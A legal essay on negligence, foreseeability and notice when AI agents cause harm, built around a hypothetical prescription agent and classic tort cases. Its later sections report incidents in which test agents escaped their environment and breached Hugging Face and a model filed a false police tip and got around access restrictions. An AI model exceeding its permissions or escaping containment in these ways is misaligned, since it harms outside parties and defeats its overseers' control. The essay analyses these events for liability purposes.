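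The developer also sells its product for profit. Justice Lillie relied on a similar point when she refused to treat Jenner, who was only driving home, like a manufacturer. Diamantis argues that whoever takes the benefits of an algorithm should bear its costs. This is a good reason to make businesses pay without proof of fault, but a weaker reason to find them negligent. Weetabix was running a business too, and that did not make Tarleton careless. In a negligence claim, profit matters mainly because it helps pay for precautions.

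### Points in the developer's favour

The Canadian heart specialists could set a limit for lorry drivers because a driving licence covers one activity and they had figures for it. The maker of a general-purpose model has no such figures. Its customers may use the same model to plan holidays, write software and renew prescriptions, and a failure rate that is harmless in one use may be fatal in another.

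The Taskforce is lenient towards makers of general-purpose models, and SCL reports that this leniency also covers uses by others that were inadequately tested. This seems fair, provided that somebody tests the use. In the example, the obvious one to test it is the company that turned a general model into a prescription agent. The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland proposed a similar approach for self-driving cars in 2022, in which a regulator would authorise particular driving features for particular conditions, such as motorways, and judge whether each was safe there.

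AI failures are also less well understood than epilepsy. Doctors have followed many patients for decades and know that missed medication makes seizures more likely. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a model released last month, and an update may make the old evidence irrelevant. Giannini and Kwik note that even the designers of these systems often cannot explain a particular output.

A developer should not be blamed for failing to predict a particular malfunction when nobody could have, but this unpredictability is a poor excuse for releasing the system. Similarly, if a doctor told a patient that nobody knew what caused his blackouts or when the next would come, a sensible patient would drive less until he knew more.

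### Criminal negligence by developers

Civil courts can order a company to pay compensation, but a death may also lead to calls for prosecution. Under the Model Penal Code, a reckless person knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregards it, while a negligent person should have known of the risk but did not. Giannini and Kwik explain why AI developers may fall outside both definitions. A driver with defective brakes can easily imagine the crash, but the owner of a self-driving car that "glitched momentarily because of a reflection off a rooftop" probably could not.

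An accused might have foreseen any of three things: that this particular family might die, that the car might hit a pedestrian, or only that something might go wrong. Every machine sometimes fails, so foreseeing only that something might go wrong cannot be enough for a crime. A developer that has seen its agent approve several dangerous doses knows about as much as Decina did, because it knows what kind of harm to expect but not when it will happen or to whom. A developer that knows only of some unexplained errors knows less, and a prosecutor would struggle to convict it.

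Many people may also have contributed to the failure, from the staff who labelled the training data to the board that wanted an early release. Perhaps none of them did anything bad enough to be a crime. Giannini and Kwik compare how Singapore, France and the United Kingdom have tried to deal with these problems.

In 2018 a committee appointed by Singapore's government proposed two offences covering all computer programs. One would punish people who rashly, negligently or knowingly created a risk to others' safety by making, altering or using a program, even if nobody was hurt. The other would punish people in charge of a program likely to cause harm, danger or "annoyance to the public" if they knowingly failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Both would have carried up to a year in prison. Giannini and Kwik think the second is far too broad, which seems right, since most software annoys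 some of its users. In 2021 a committee of the Singapore Academy of Law found that neither offence made clear what people had to do. It suggested workplace safety law as another model, under which whoever was best placed to act would have to take reasonably practicable precautions.

In France, a 2021 law protects a driver from criminal liability for offences that happen while an automated system is properly in control of the car. The protection ends if the driver ignores a request to take over. The manufacturer can be guilty of unintentionally causing death or injury while the system is in control, but only if prosecutors prove fault. The law identifies the right defendant but leaves the hard question, what the manufacturer should have known, to be settled under ordinary criminal law.

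**United Kingdom.** The Law Commissions proposed a similar immunity for the person in the driving seat, whom they call the "user-in-charge". They also proposed new offences for companies that withhold safety information from the regulator or misrepresent it. Senior managers who consented to this would be guilty too, and the offences would be more serious if the deception led to a death or serious injury. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 broadly follows these proposals.

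The immunity for users is probably the closest thing in current law to automatism for AI. It excuses a person because something else was in control, and it ends when the person ignores a warning. Similarly, a driver who feels sleepy and keeps driving loses the excuse of automatism because of prior fault.

For rare episodes, the British offences look the most promising. A prosecutor would only have to show that the company had misled the regulator about safety, without reproducing the malfunction or finding the engineer who caused it. Giannini and Kwik also favour these offences because they punish conduct close to what people in these companies actually do. But the offences could also reward ignorance. Giannini and Kwik quote Rebecca Williams, who warned a House of Lords committee that the less people know about what a system is doing, "the more they will be able to deny liability". They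 want compulsory training for users so that nobody can rely on that excuse. Developers would need a matching duty to test their systems and count the failures, because a company that has not looked for dangerous approvals has no findings to disclose.

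## What developers and deployers should foresee

Whether a court finds a harm foreseeable depends largely on how the court describes the event. Suppose an AI agent approves a dangerous dose and the patient sues the developer. The patient will say, correctly, that everyone knows AI agents sometimes get doses wrong. The developer will answer, also correctly, that nobody could have known its agent would approve this dose for this patient on this day.

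| Description of the event | Can the developer foresee it? | Can a clinic foresee it? |
|---|---|---|
| Something will go wrong | Yes | Yes |
| The agent will sometimes approve a dangerous dose | Yes | Yes |
| The agent will approve a dangerous dose for patients who take a particular pair of medicines | Only from tests or earlier incidents | Usually only if the developer warns it |
| The agent will approve this dose for this patient today | No | No |

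A sensible court would describe the harm just specifically enough to suggest a precaution. "A dangerous dose" meets that test because it suggests setting an upper limit for each medicine. "Something will go wrong" is too general, since it is true of every machine and does not help anyone prevent the harm. The description need not identify which patient will get the wrong dose, because a pharmacist who checks every order will catch it anyway.

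### The kind of harm and its exact course

On 8 November 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for a tea break and left an open manhole under a canvas tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp inside to explore. The younger boy tripped over the lamp and knocked it into the hole, where the escaping paraffin turned to vapour and exploded. He fell in and suffered severe burns. Experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, and the Scottish courts rejected his claim for that reason.

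In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), all five judges in the House of Lords held that it was enough that the workmen should have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child, as one did. Lord Reid said that a defendant escapes liability only if the damage differs in kind from what was foreseeable. The lamp was "a known source of danger", so it did not matter that nobody could have predicted how it would behave. Lord Jenkins pointed out that the opposite rule would be arbitrary, because a boy who spilled burning paraffin on himself would receive compensation but a boy whose lamp exploded in his face would not.

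An American court had reached a similar result after a stranger accident. Abnormal Use's *The Flaming Rat Case* describes *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), in which a machinist was cleaning a machine with gasoline in a small room with a lit gas heater. A rat ran from the machine to the heater, caught fire and ran back, igniting the fumes and killing the machinist. Mississippi's supreme court held the employer liable because anyone could foresee a fire when someone uses gasoline near an open flame.

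These cases do not explain how to sort harms into kinds. Suppose the prescription agent can also edit the clinic's calendar, and during an episode it deletes an appointment, so a patient misses a cancer scan. A court might treat this as one more medical error, like a wrong dose, or as a different kind of harm. The best guide is probably what the developer allowed the agent to do. A company that lets an agent edit a calendar should expect it to make a wrong edit at some point.

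A developer might also rely on *Muir v Glasgow Corporation* (1943), which the judges discussed in *Hughes*. A man carrying a tea urn let it slip for an unknown reason, and the tea scalded several children. Their claim failed mainly because the manageress had no reason to expect danger. But one judge added that, without knowing which risk had caused the accident, nobody could decide whether she should have foreseen it. A developer could say the same about an episode that no engineer can explain. That argument should fail if the patient can show that the agent approved the dose, because the agent is the known source of danger, like the lamp in *Hughes*. The argument would be stronger if a clerk had retyped the order and might have introduced the error.

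### How American courts choose the description

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) considers personal injuries caused by AI agents that carry out many steps with little or no human oversight. American courts consider foreseeability at three stages of a negligence claim and do not always describe the event the same way.

A judge first decides whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability at this stage, but most states still do. Abungu relies on a 2011 survey by the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, who found that most courts examine the particular injury or risk in the case, and that only a handful consistently ask whether the defendant's conduct created a general range of harm.

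A jury then usually decides whether the defendant was careless, considering how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was and what precautions were available. Most states do not require the exact injury to have been foreseeable. In one of Cardi's examples, two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because they expose other people to the same dangers.

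The jury also decides on *proximate cause*, which is whether the injury was closely enough connected to the carelessness. The injury must be of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk. According to Abungu, a claim can also fail because the chain of events was unexpected, which would give AI developers an obvious defence. But in the case the article cites for this point, the court held that the injury was foreseeable. A railway collision had sent an engine around a circular track until it hit a passenger in a second crash.

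The duty stage is the riskiest for victims because a judge can dismiss the claim before a jury hears it. Abungu imagines an agent that schedules a hospital's operations and wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, and the patient dies. In a state such as New York, where judges look closely at the facts, the developer could argue that the error came from an unforeseeable interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. If the judge agreed, the family would lose without a jury considering how well the developer had tested the agent.

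### Unpredictability as a design choice

Some scholars think that AI's unpredictability should make courts more cautious about finding harm foreseeable. Yavar Bathaee, whom Abungu discusses, asks how a reasonable person could foresee what a system will do if even its builders cannot.

Abungu replies that developers chose to make their AI systems unpredictable. Engineers always leave some matters outside a design, and the article calls these decisions "abstraction choices". The designer of a coffee machine, for instance, decides how it turns water and beans into coffee, but not where the water comes from. AI developers choose large neural networks over more transparent methods, such as decision trees, because the networks perform better. They also train a model towards a goal instead of writing a rule for every situation. A company that gives up predictability for performance should not be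 able to use unpredictability as a defence.

A developer could object that systems this complex are inherently opaque, or point to the money AI companies spend on understanding their models. Abungu answers that developers chose the complexity and that the research tries to fix a problem they had already accepted. A developer could also say that the whole industry builds AI this way, but American courts have often held that a common practice can still be careless.

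The argument is strongest where the developer had a real alternative. A decision tree could not interpret a doctor's free-text notes, so requiring one would amount to forbidding the agent. But the developer could have a neural network read the notes and use a fixed rule that anyone can inspect to set the maximum dose. The developer also decides whether the agent picks its answers at random. Turning off this randomness would make many failures repeatable, although the agent could still fail on an unusual input.

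Under Abungu's fairly modest proposal, judges at the duty stage would treat as foreseeable any personal injury caused by the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of the developer's agent. (Misalignment means that the agent acts against its makers' intentions.) The patient would not have to trace the injury to a particular design choice. The law would change most in states such as New York. It would not change in Oregon, which already presumes foreseeability in effect. Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but let policy reasons defeat it. Under the proposal, they would accept only extraordinary reasons, such as national security.

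Juries would still decide whether the developer was careless and whether that carelessness was the proximate cause of the harm. The heart patient's family would therefore get their case to a jury, but the developer could still win by showing that it had designed and tested the agent with reasonable care. The proposal excludes purely financial losses because, as Abungu notes, negligence law has long protected people's bodies more strongly than their money. It also covers only claims against developers, so it leaves open what a clinic should foresee.

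### The Taskforce's test

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reaches a similar conclusion for England and Wales. It considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI system causes autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted by Pinsent Masons).

The words "of the kind" are essential. The Taskforce's definition of AI includes unpredictable output, so an exception for harm caused by one particular unpredictable output would protect every developer from liability.

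Taken literally, though, the sentence goes too far, because it bases liability on foreseeability alone, without requiring carelessness. The drafters are unlikely to have intended this, since Mishcon de Reya report that they would apply the normal principles of negligence. It is safer to read the sentence as a prediction that a company that could foresee such acts and still let the agent act alone will usually have taken too little care. The Taskforce adds that much will depend on what the system can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely people supervised it or should have.

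The Taskforce's test is whether the kind of act was foreseeable, whereas *Hughes* is mainly about whether the kind of harm was. This could matter to the patient who missed the cancer scan, because late treatment is a familiar harm in any clinic, but few people would expect a prescription agent to delete appointments. An English court could avoid the difficulty by describing the act more broadly, as a wrong change to a record that the agent had permission to edit.

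### Small risks and cheap precautions

Even when a company can foresee a harm, it may be entitled to do nothing if the risk is small enough. In *Bolton v Stone*, the cricket case, Miss Stone argued that a single ball in the road was enough to warn the club, because it could obviously happen again. Lord Porter disagreed. He thought the evidence showed six such hits in 38 years, and required "sufficient probability to lead a reasonable man to anticipate" injury. He said that if a mere possibility were enough, no one could safely fly an aeroplane or drive a car.

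Lord Reid, who had also sat in *Bolton*, later explained the limits of this excuse. In *The Wagon Mound No.2*, a ship leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour because someone had failed to close a valve. Sparks from welding ignited the oil, and the fire destroyed several boats and a wharf. In 1966 the Privy Council, which heard appeals from New South Wales, held the defendants liable because a fire, though unlikely, would be serious and would have cost nothing to prevent.

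According to the summary in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty (The Wagon Mound)*, Lord Reid said that a reasonable person would ignore a small but real risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The ship's engineer had no such reason, since leaking the oil was an offence and wasted money. Lord Reid also noted that so much oil must have taken a long time to escape, and that a vigilant engineer would have noticed it early. The developer of the prescription agent is in a similar position to the engineer if the agent has been in service for months and nobody has looked at the doses it approves.

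### Applying the cases to the clinic and the developer

Each clinic can expect one dangerous approval in 20 years, whereas in *Bolton* a ball left the cricket ground about once every six years, on Lord Porter's figures. These frequencies understate the clinic's relative risk, because a ball in the road usually hits nobody, while every dangerous dose is meant for a patient. Under *Bolton*, a clinic might still be justified in not hiring another pharmacist to check 5,000 renewals a year, but under *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* it would have no excuse for switching off a free dose warning because staff found it annoying.

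What a clinic should foresee also depends on what the developer has told it. The Future of Life Institute (2023), a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, points out that developers know more than deployers about how they tested a system and what data they trained it on, and argues that developers should bear more liability where they know more. A clinic that has received no warning can foresee only that doses will sometimes be wrong. If the developer has warned it about a particular pair of medicines, the clinic should check orders that combine them itself or stop using the agent for those orders.

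The developer can expect 20 dangerous approvals a year, so it cannot call the event improbable. A large developer should also take some precautions that a small one could reasonably skip, even though each patient faces the same risk of 1 in 100,000 whether the developer serves one clinic or 400. Programming a dose limit costs about the same however many clinics use the agent, but with 400 clinics it prevents 400 times as many dangerous approvals. Paying pharmacists to check every order costs 400 times as much and also prevents 400 times as many, so it is no better value for a large developer than for a small one.

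A court should compare the cost of a dose limit with all the dangerous approvals it would prevent, even if the developer considers each cause of error separately. Suppose 20 different flaws each produce one dangerous approval a year. Finding any single flaw may not seem worth the effort, but the developer would still have reason to set a dose limit, because it would catch errors from many of the flaws at once.

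### Whether broad descriptions create strict liability

Even if a dangerous dose is always foreseeable, developers will not necessarily have to pay for every one. When harm is foreseeable, the court goes on to ask whether the defendant took reasonable precautions, which it would not ask under strict liability. In *Bolton*, the club won even though it knew that a ball might reach the road.

Developers have better grounds to worry about Abungu's proposed category. Misuse, misalignment and malfunction cover nearly every way an agent could injure someone, so foreseeability would exclude almost nothing at the duty stage. The outcome would then depend on jurors who already know about the injury and may find it hard to believe that a careful company did not foresee it. Courts try to limit hindsight by considering only what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, but it is doubtful that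 jurors can do this well.

The tort scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to taking foreseeability out of the duty stage for a different reason. They think a duty to prevent unforeseeable injuries is unfair and would not make anyone more careful, since people cannot guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, and that a broad duty might encourage general precautions, such as more transparent designs.

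The argument for general caution is convincing for rare malfunctions because a developer can prevent much of the harm without foreseeing its cause. A dose limit, for example, stops an excessive dose whether it came from an unlucky random draw, a bad update or a server error.

### Whether narrow descriptions reward ignorance

Suppose one developer tests its agent on unusual combinations of medicines and finds a dangerous pair, while a rival runs no such tests. If a court asks only whether each company could foresee trouble with that pair, the rival can truthfully say it had no idea, and the company that looked for problems would be worse off.

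Lord Reid's test partly solves this, because it covers risks that a person "knows or ought to know". But the rival could still argue that even reasonable testing would have missed this pair, and it might well be right when the failure is as rare as 1 in 100,000. A broader description removes this advantage, because both companies know without testing that agents sometimes get doses wrong. Abungu adds that American courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof to defendants whose conduct left the victim without evidence, and wants similar reasoning to apply to unpredictable AI.

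The narrow description is still useful when the patient says that the developer should have blocked the dangerous pair, because the court then has to ask whether the developer knew or should have known about that pair. If the complaint is that the agent had no dose limit, it is enough that the developer could foresee dangerous doses. The right level of description therefore depends on which precaution the patient says was missing. A patient's lawyer would usually do better to choose a precaution that works against many causes.

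No rule requires judges to reason this way. Abungu cites a warning by Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues that it is unclear how courts will decide which injuries from AI are unforeseeable. Until appeal courts settle how to describe an accident of this kind, two judges could easily disagree about whether it was foreseeable.

### When reasonable care leaves some risk

Suppose the developer takes every reasonable precaution and the number of dangerous approvals falls from 20 a year to five. It can foresee those five but cannot prevent them at a reasonable cost. Hawthorne argues in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to third parties, companies must consider whether negligence is an adequate framework for the harm.

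In some of these cases, reasonable care means not using the agent at all. Decina could have chosen not to drive, even though he could not stop his seizures. If the agent injured more patients than the doctors it replaced had, without an offsetting benefit, releasing it would be careless however well the developer had tested it.

The agent may also make fewer dangerous errors than doctors. If doctors make one dangerous approval in every 20,000 renewals, as in the earlier comparison, they would make 100 in 2 million, compared with the improved agent's five. Withdrawing the agent would lead to 95 more dangerous approvals a year, so a court could hardly call its release careless. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce warns professionals that they could be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it.

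Hawthorne's doubt is justified for the patients who receive those last five doses. Like the Mansfields, whose shop Tarleton's lorry hit, they would lose their claims because nobody had been careless. Describing the risk more broadly would not help them, since the developer could admit it foresaw all five doses and still have a complete defence.

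## When earlier incidents put a company on notice

The developer of the prescription agent can foresee dangerous doses before the agent approves one, but an actual incident still changes the developer's legal position. Decina knew from his own seizures that he might black out, which is more specific than knowing that people sometimes do. Similarly, once the agent has approved one dangerous dose, the developer knows that this agent, with its present safeguards, can harm a patient. The developer then has *notice*, which is information from which a company knows or should know of a danger. A precaution that seemed too expensive when the risk was theoretical may now be reasonable, and a court can measure how long the company took to act after it had notice.

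### What makes an earlier incident count

The earlier incident has to resemble the later one in a relevant way. American courts generally admit evidence of other accidents only if they were substantially similar to the victim's own, but many relax this rule when the victim uses the evidence only to show notice. That makes sense, because an incident can warn of a later one without matching it exactly. If the agent approved ten times the right dose of a blood thinner in March, the developer has notice that it might do the same with a heart drug in June. A misspelt address in March would not give the developer that notice. A good test is whether a competent investigation of the first incident would have led to a precaution that prevented the second.

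An incident's severity depends on the harm it could have caused. When a pharmacist catches an agent's lethal dosing error, the developer learns as much about the agent as it would if the patient had died. One such incident should be enough to start an investigation, but a company can reasonably wait for a pattern before investigating minor errors.

How much a given number of incidents matters as evidence depends on exposure. At the example's episode rate, a single clinic has about a 1-in-830 chance of two dangerous approvals in the same year. But with 400 clinics, the chance that at least one of them has two is about 38%, so the developer should expect such a pair every few years by luck alone. The developer cannot tell from the count whether a particular pair is luck, but it can easily compare the two orders, which might reveal a shared cause.

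Finally, the information must have reached someone who could act on it, or would have done so if the company had been reasonably organised. A complaint in a receptionist's notebook may never reach the engineer who could have fixed the problem.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, and only 11 were installed. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to at least six patients, some of whom died. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) traced how the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, responded to each report.

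| Date | What happened | What the manufacturer did |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | A woman in Marietta, Georgia, suffered a radiation burn, and the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could have caused it | Said that it could not |
| July 1985 | A patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an overdose | Could not reproduce the fault, blamed a switch, modified the machines and told users they were safer |
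| December 1985 | A woman in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip after treatment on a modified machine | Replied in February 1986 that the machine could not have caused this and that it knew of no similar cases |
| March 1986 | A patient in Tyler, Texas, received an overdose | Said again that an overdose was impossible |
| April 1986 | A second patient in Tyler received an overdose, and the hospital's physicist and the operator worked out how to reproduce the fault | Found the software error and reported it to the US regulator |

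The manufacturer had notice after Hamilton by almost any test, since the harm was severe and its own engineers had investigated. Its main mistake was to treat its failure to reproduce an intermittent fault as evidence that the machine was safe. The new switch addressed a cause that nobody had confirmed, so the company should have kept investigating. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the engineers wrongly assumed that the hardware was to blame and examined nothing else, and their first safety analysis had left out the software.

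In January 1987, another patient in Yakima received an overdose because of a different software error. The manufacturer had never seen that error before, but it had known since April 1986 that faulty software could deliver an overdose. That should be enough to put it on notice, because a check on the dose itself would have protected patients from both errors.

These judgments involve some uncertainty about what individuals inside the company knew. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so only partial information exists about how the company managed its software.

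### Whose knowledge counts

Courts generally treat what an employee learns as known to the company if it concerns that employee's job, so a report to the engineer who handles dosing errors counts, but a remark to a salesman at a conference may not. Criminal courts sometimes look to senior officials instead. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes two approaches to corporate crime: holding the company liable for what any employee does within the scope of the job, and treating the intentions of senior officials as the company's own.

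American courts disagree about whether to combine employees' knowledge when no single employee knew enough to make the company liable. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals as the law required. The trial judge told the jury to add together what all the employees knew. The appeal court approved, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff. In 2010, another federal appeal court rejected this "collective knowledge" approach in a fraud case against the contractor Science Applications International. It worried that a jury could find the company had a guilty mind by combining what different employees innocently knew, even if they had never spoken to each other.

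The second court was right about fraud, because a lie requires somebody who knows the statement is false. But a patient who sues for negligence can usually avoid the dispute, because she does not have to prove that the developer knew about the dangerous pair of medicines. She can argue that a company selling a prescription agent should have had one place where staff collected and compared every report of a wrong dose. If the court agrees, the developer has constructive knowledge of whatever that comparison would have revealed. She would still have to show that a reasonable system would have connected the reports before she was injured, which may be difficult if there were only two and they described the problem differently.

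### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models, running with reduced safeguards, got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The events lasted for weeks rather than a brief episode, but they show how knowledge can be scattered around a company. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

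| Date | Who knew | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent was exchanging unauthorised messages, and agents had reached the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | On-call staff | A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity by agents | Decided not to stop the test |
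| 5 July | The security team | Agents had caused an outage in an internal service | Fixed known weaknesses, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI | The breach of Hugging Face was at its height | Nothing |
| 17 July | OpenAI staff | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19–21 July | The security team | A new alert led to evidence that OpenAI's own agents were responsible | Began stopping the tests, told Hugging Face and made a public statement |

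OpenAI has conceded that, with the benefit of hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could ...". Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company.

UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) considers how English law would treat a similar case. It suggests that OpenAI may not have been negligent if the weakness in its software was not reasonably evident, but that the publicity may make later escapes foreseeable. The second point is persuasive, but the first gives too little weight to the events of May and June. On 27 June, people who could have stopped the test knew that agents were behaving suspiciously, and that conclusion does not depend on combining what different employees knew.

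The team in May had already seen agents reach the internet. Anyone who knew this and also knew of the alert about unauthorised activity on OpenAI's own network would have had good reason to fear for outsiders. If the on-call staff had only the alert, OpenAI could fairly defend them by saying that such activity is different from an attack on another company. Even if a court refused to combine the two facts, it could still find that a company testing its models' hacking skills should have made sure that the people deciding whether to continue knew both.

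### Training data and risk scores

Mukherjee and Chang propose another way to establish what a developer should have known. They would let courts use features of an AI system as evidence about the people behind it, without treating the system as a legal person. The goals it pursues would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. If a risk was evident from the training data, or if the system's internal scores marked an action as dangerous, the developer would struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

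The idea works well for risk scores. Suppose the prescription agent gives every order a score from 0 to 1, and an order scored at 0.95 went through because nobody had set a threshold. The developer built the score, could have read it and chose not to act on it. An agent's written reasoning might serve a similar purpose. During the Hugging Face breach, one of OpenAI's agents described its own actions as "arguably unauthorized". A program could have searched for such remarks and alerted someone, even though no human had that thought.

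Training data is a weaker basis for notice. A general-purpose model has probably processed text about nearly every danger in medicine, so if that counted, its developer would have notice of them all. Records of how the model behaved in training are more informative. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during one training run, and that the training had then reinforced this behaviour. But it found this afterwards, using monitoring it had improved with lessons from the incident. A court should therefore ask what a reasonable developer would have checked before the breach.

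A developer might also respond to the proposal by removing its risk scores. Courts could discourage this by treating a system without scores as having poor safety features, which would count against the developer under the third part of the test.

### Other companies' incidents and published research

A company can also get notice from outside. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed after operations in 1947 because their anaesthetic had been contaminated through invisible cracks in its glass containers. The danger became generally known only when a textbook described it in 1951. The Court of Appeal held that the hospital had not been negligent, and Lord Denning warned against judging a 1947 accident with the knowledge of 1954. A hospital that used the same method after 1951 would have had a much weaker defence, even if none of its own patients had been hurt before.

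AI developers already treat each other's incidents as warnings. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs in response to OpenAI's disclosure and found that its own models had broken into three organisations. It published the finding on 30 July. Any developer that ran a similar test in August without checking whether the models could reach the internet would struggle to claim that a break-in was unforeseeable. The same news would mean much less to a clinic, which has no reason to connect a hacking test with prescription renewals.

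Research is harder to assess because there is so much of it and the experiments are often contrived. To help others measure similar failures, for example, Anthropic's researchers have published case studies of agents that altered records or hid changes to code. A developer that reads them learns that agents can behave this way, but not whether its own product does. Such a paper should therefore oblige the developer to test its product, but not to withdraw it. A small clinic should be able to rely on its supplier to read this research.

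Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that American jurors may see an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

### Anthropic and the false police tip

On 18 July 2026, three days before OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it filled in the police tip form, writing that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but the instructions did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

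Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described this and other unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In some cases, Claude had worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or a token. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal impact. It cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

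Whether Anthropic had notice by 18 July depends on how much it should have known about its own records. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a test, but nobody at Anthropic realised this until August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search missed the transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found no further cases as serious as the four Anthropic already knew about.

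No team of people could read 481 million transcripts, but Anthropic searched them with software within weeks of deciding to do so, which suggests it could have run some search earlier. It also had general warnings. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that its earlier published reports on its models had described both underlying behaviours. Even so, a break-in during a hacking test is only loosely similar to a made-up tip on a public web page, so it would be harsh to say that the January incident gave notice of the July one.

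The case against Anthropic is stronger for the period after July. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that another Claude model it had been testing took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) accepts that these actions affected real people and organisations. By 4 August, the company had good reason to look for any unwanted action on a real website, not only break-ins. Such a search might have found the false tip in August.

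### Animals that are dangerous only at times

In negligence, a company with notice can still escape liability by responding carefully. English law is stricter with people who keep animals. Under the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is strictly liable for the harm it does. The keeper of an ordinary animal is strictly liable only if three conditions are met:

- The animal was likely to cause that kind of damage, or any damage it caused was likely to be severe.
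- This was due to a characteristic that such animals do not normally have, or have only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
- The keeper knew of the characteristic. The knowledge of an employee in charge of the animal also counts.

In *Mirvahedy v Henley and another* (2003), horses badly frightened by something unknown fled their field, and one collided with a car. The keepers had fenced the field adequately and had not been negligent. According to Litigation Letter's *Liability for panicking horses*, the House of Lords still held them liable, by three votes to two. The keepers knew that horses panic when severely frightened. Liability did not require them to know that these particular horses were nervous.

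The Court of Appeal's *Ford v Seymour-Williams* (2021) shows the limits of the rule. A horse reared and fell on Lisa Ford, a groom, probably because its heart was failing. Her employer knew that horses sometimes rear, but neither of them knew that a horse might do so because of a catastrophic internal injury. Ford lost her claim because the keeper must know of the particular circumstance that brings out the dangerous behaviour. Her lawyer objected that victims who discovered more about the trigger would find it harder to win. Lady Justice Carr replied that each case depends on its own evidence.

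The Act does not apply to software, but it is the nearest English rule to strict liability for a known intermittent danger. If it did, a developer that knew its agent failed on a particular pair of medicines would have to pay for all resulting injuries, however carefully it had tried to prevent them. That seems fair for a known trigger, because the developer could have blocked orders for that pair but chose to keep accepting them. The Law Commission gave a similar reason in 1967, when it compared an apparently harmless animal to a "wolf in sheep's clothing" if its keeper knows it is dangerous.

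The rule would work badly for other episodes. Under *Ford*, a developer that knew its agent sometimes got doses wrong could escape liability if the trigger was an abbreviation it had never considered. A purely random error might fall outside the rule. Lord Nicholls described in *Mirvahedy* a cow that stumbles and crushes someone. The injury may well be severe, but it results from the cow's size and weight, which are normal for all cows at all times, so the keeper might not be strictly liable. An agent resembles that cow if it has the same small chance of error on every order and all its competitors have that chance too. English judges have criticised this part of the Act for decades, as Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving things 256* (2025) notes, so Parliament would be unwise to copy its wording for AI.

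According to DWF's *Court of Appeal provides welcome confirmation on the Animals Act 1971*, a court can infer a keeper's knowledge from what horse owners generally know. This feature would be worth keeping for AI developers, because a developer could then not claim ignorance of a trigger that the rest of the industry knew about.

### What the deployer knows

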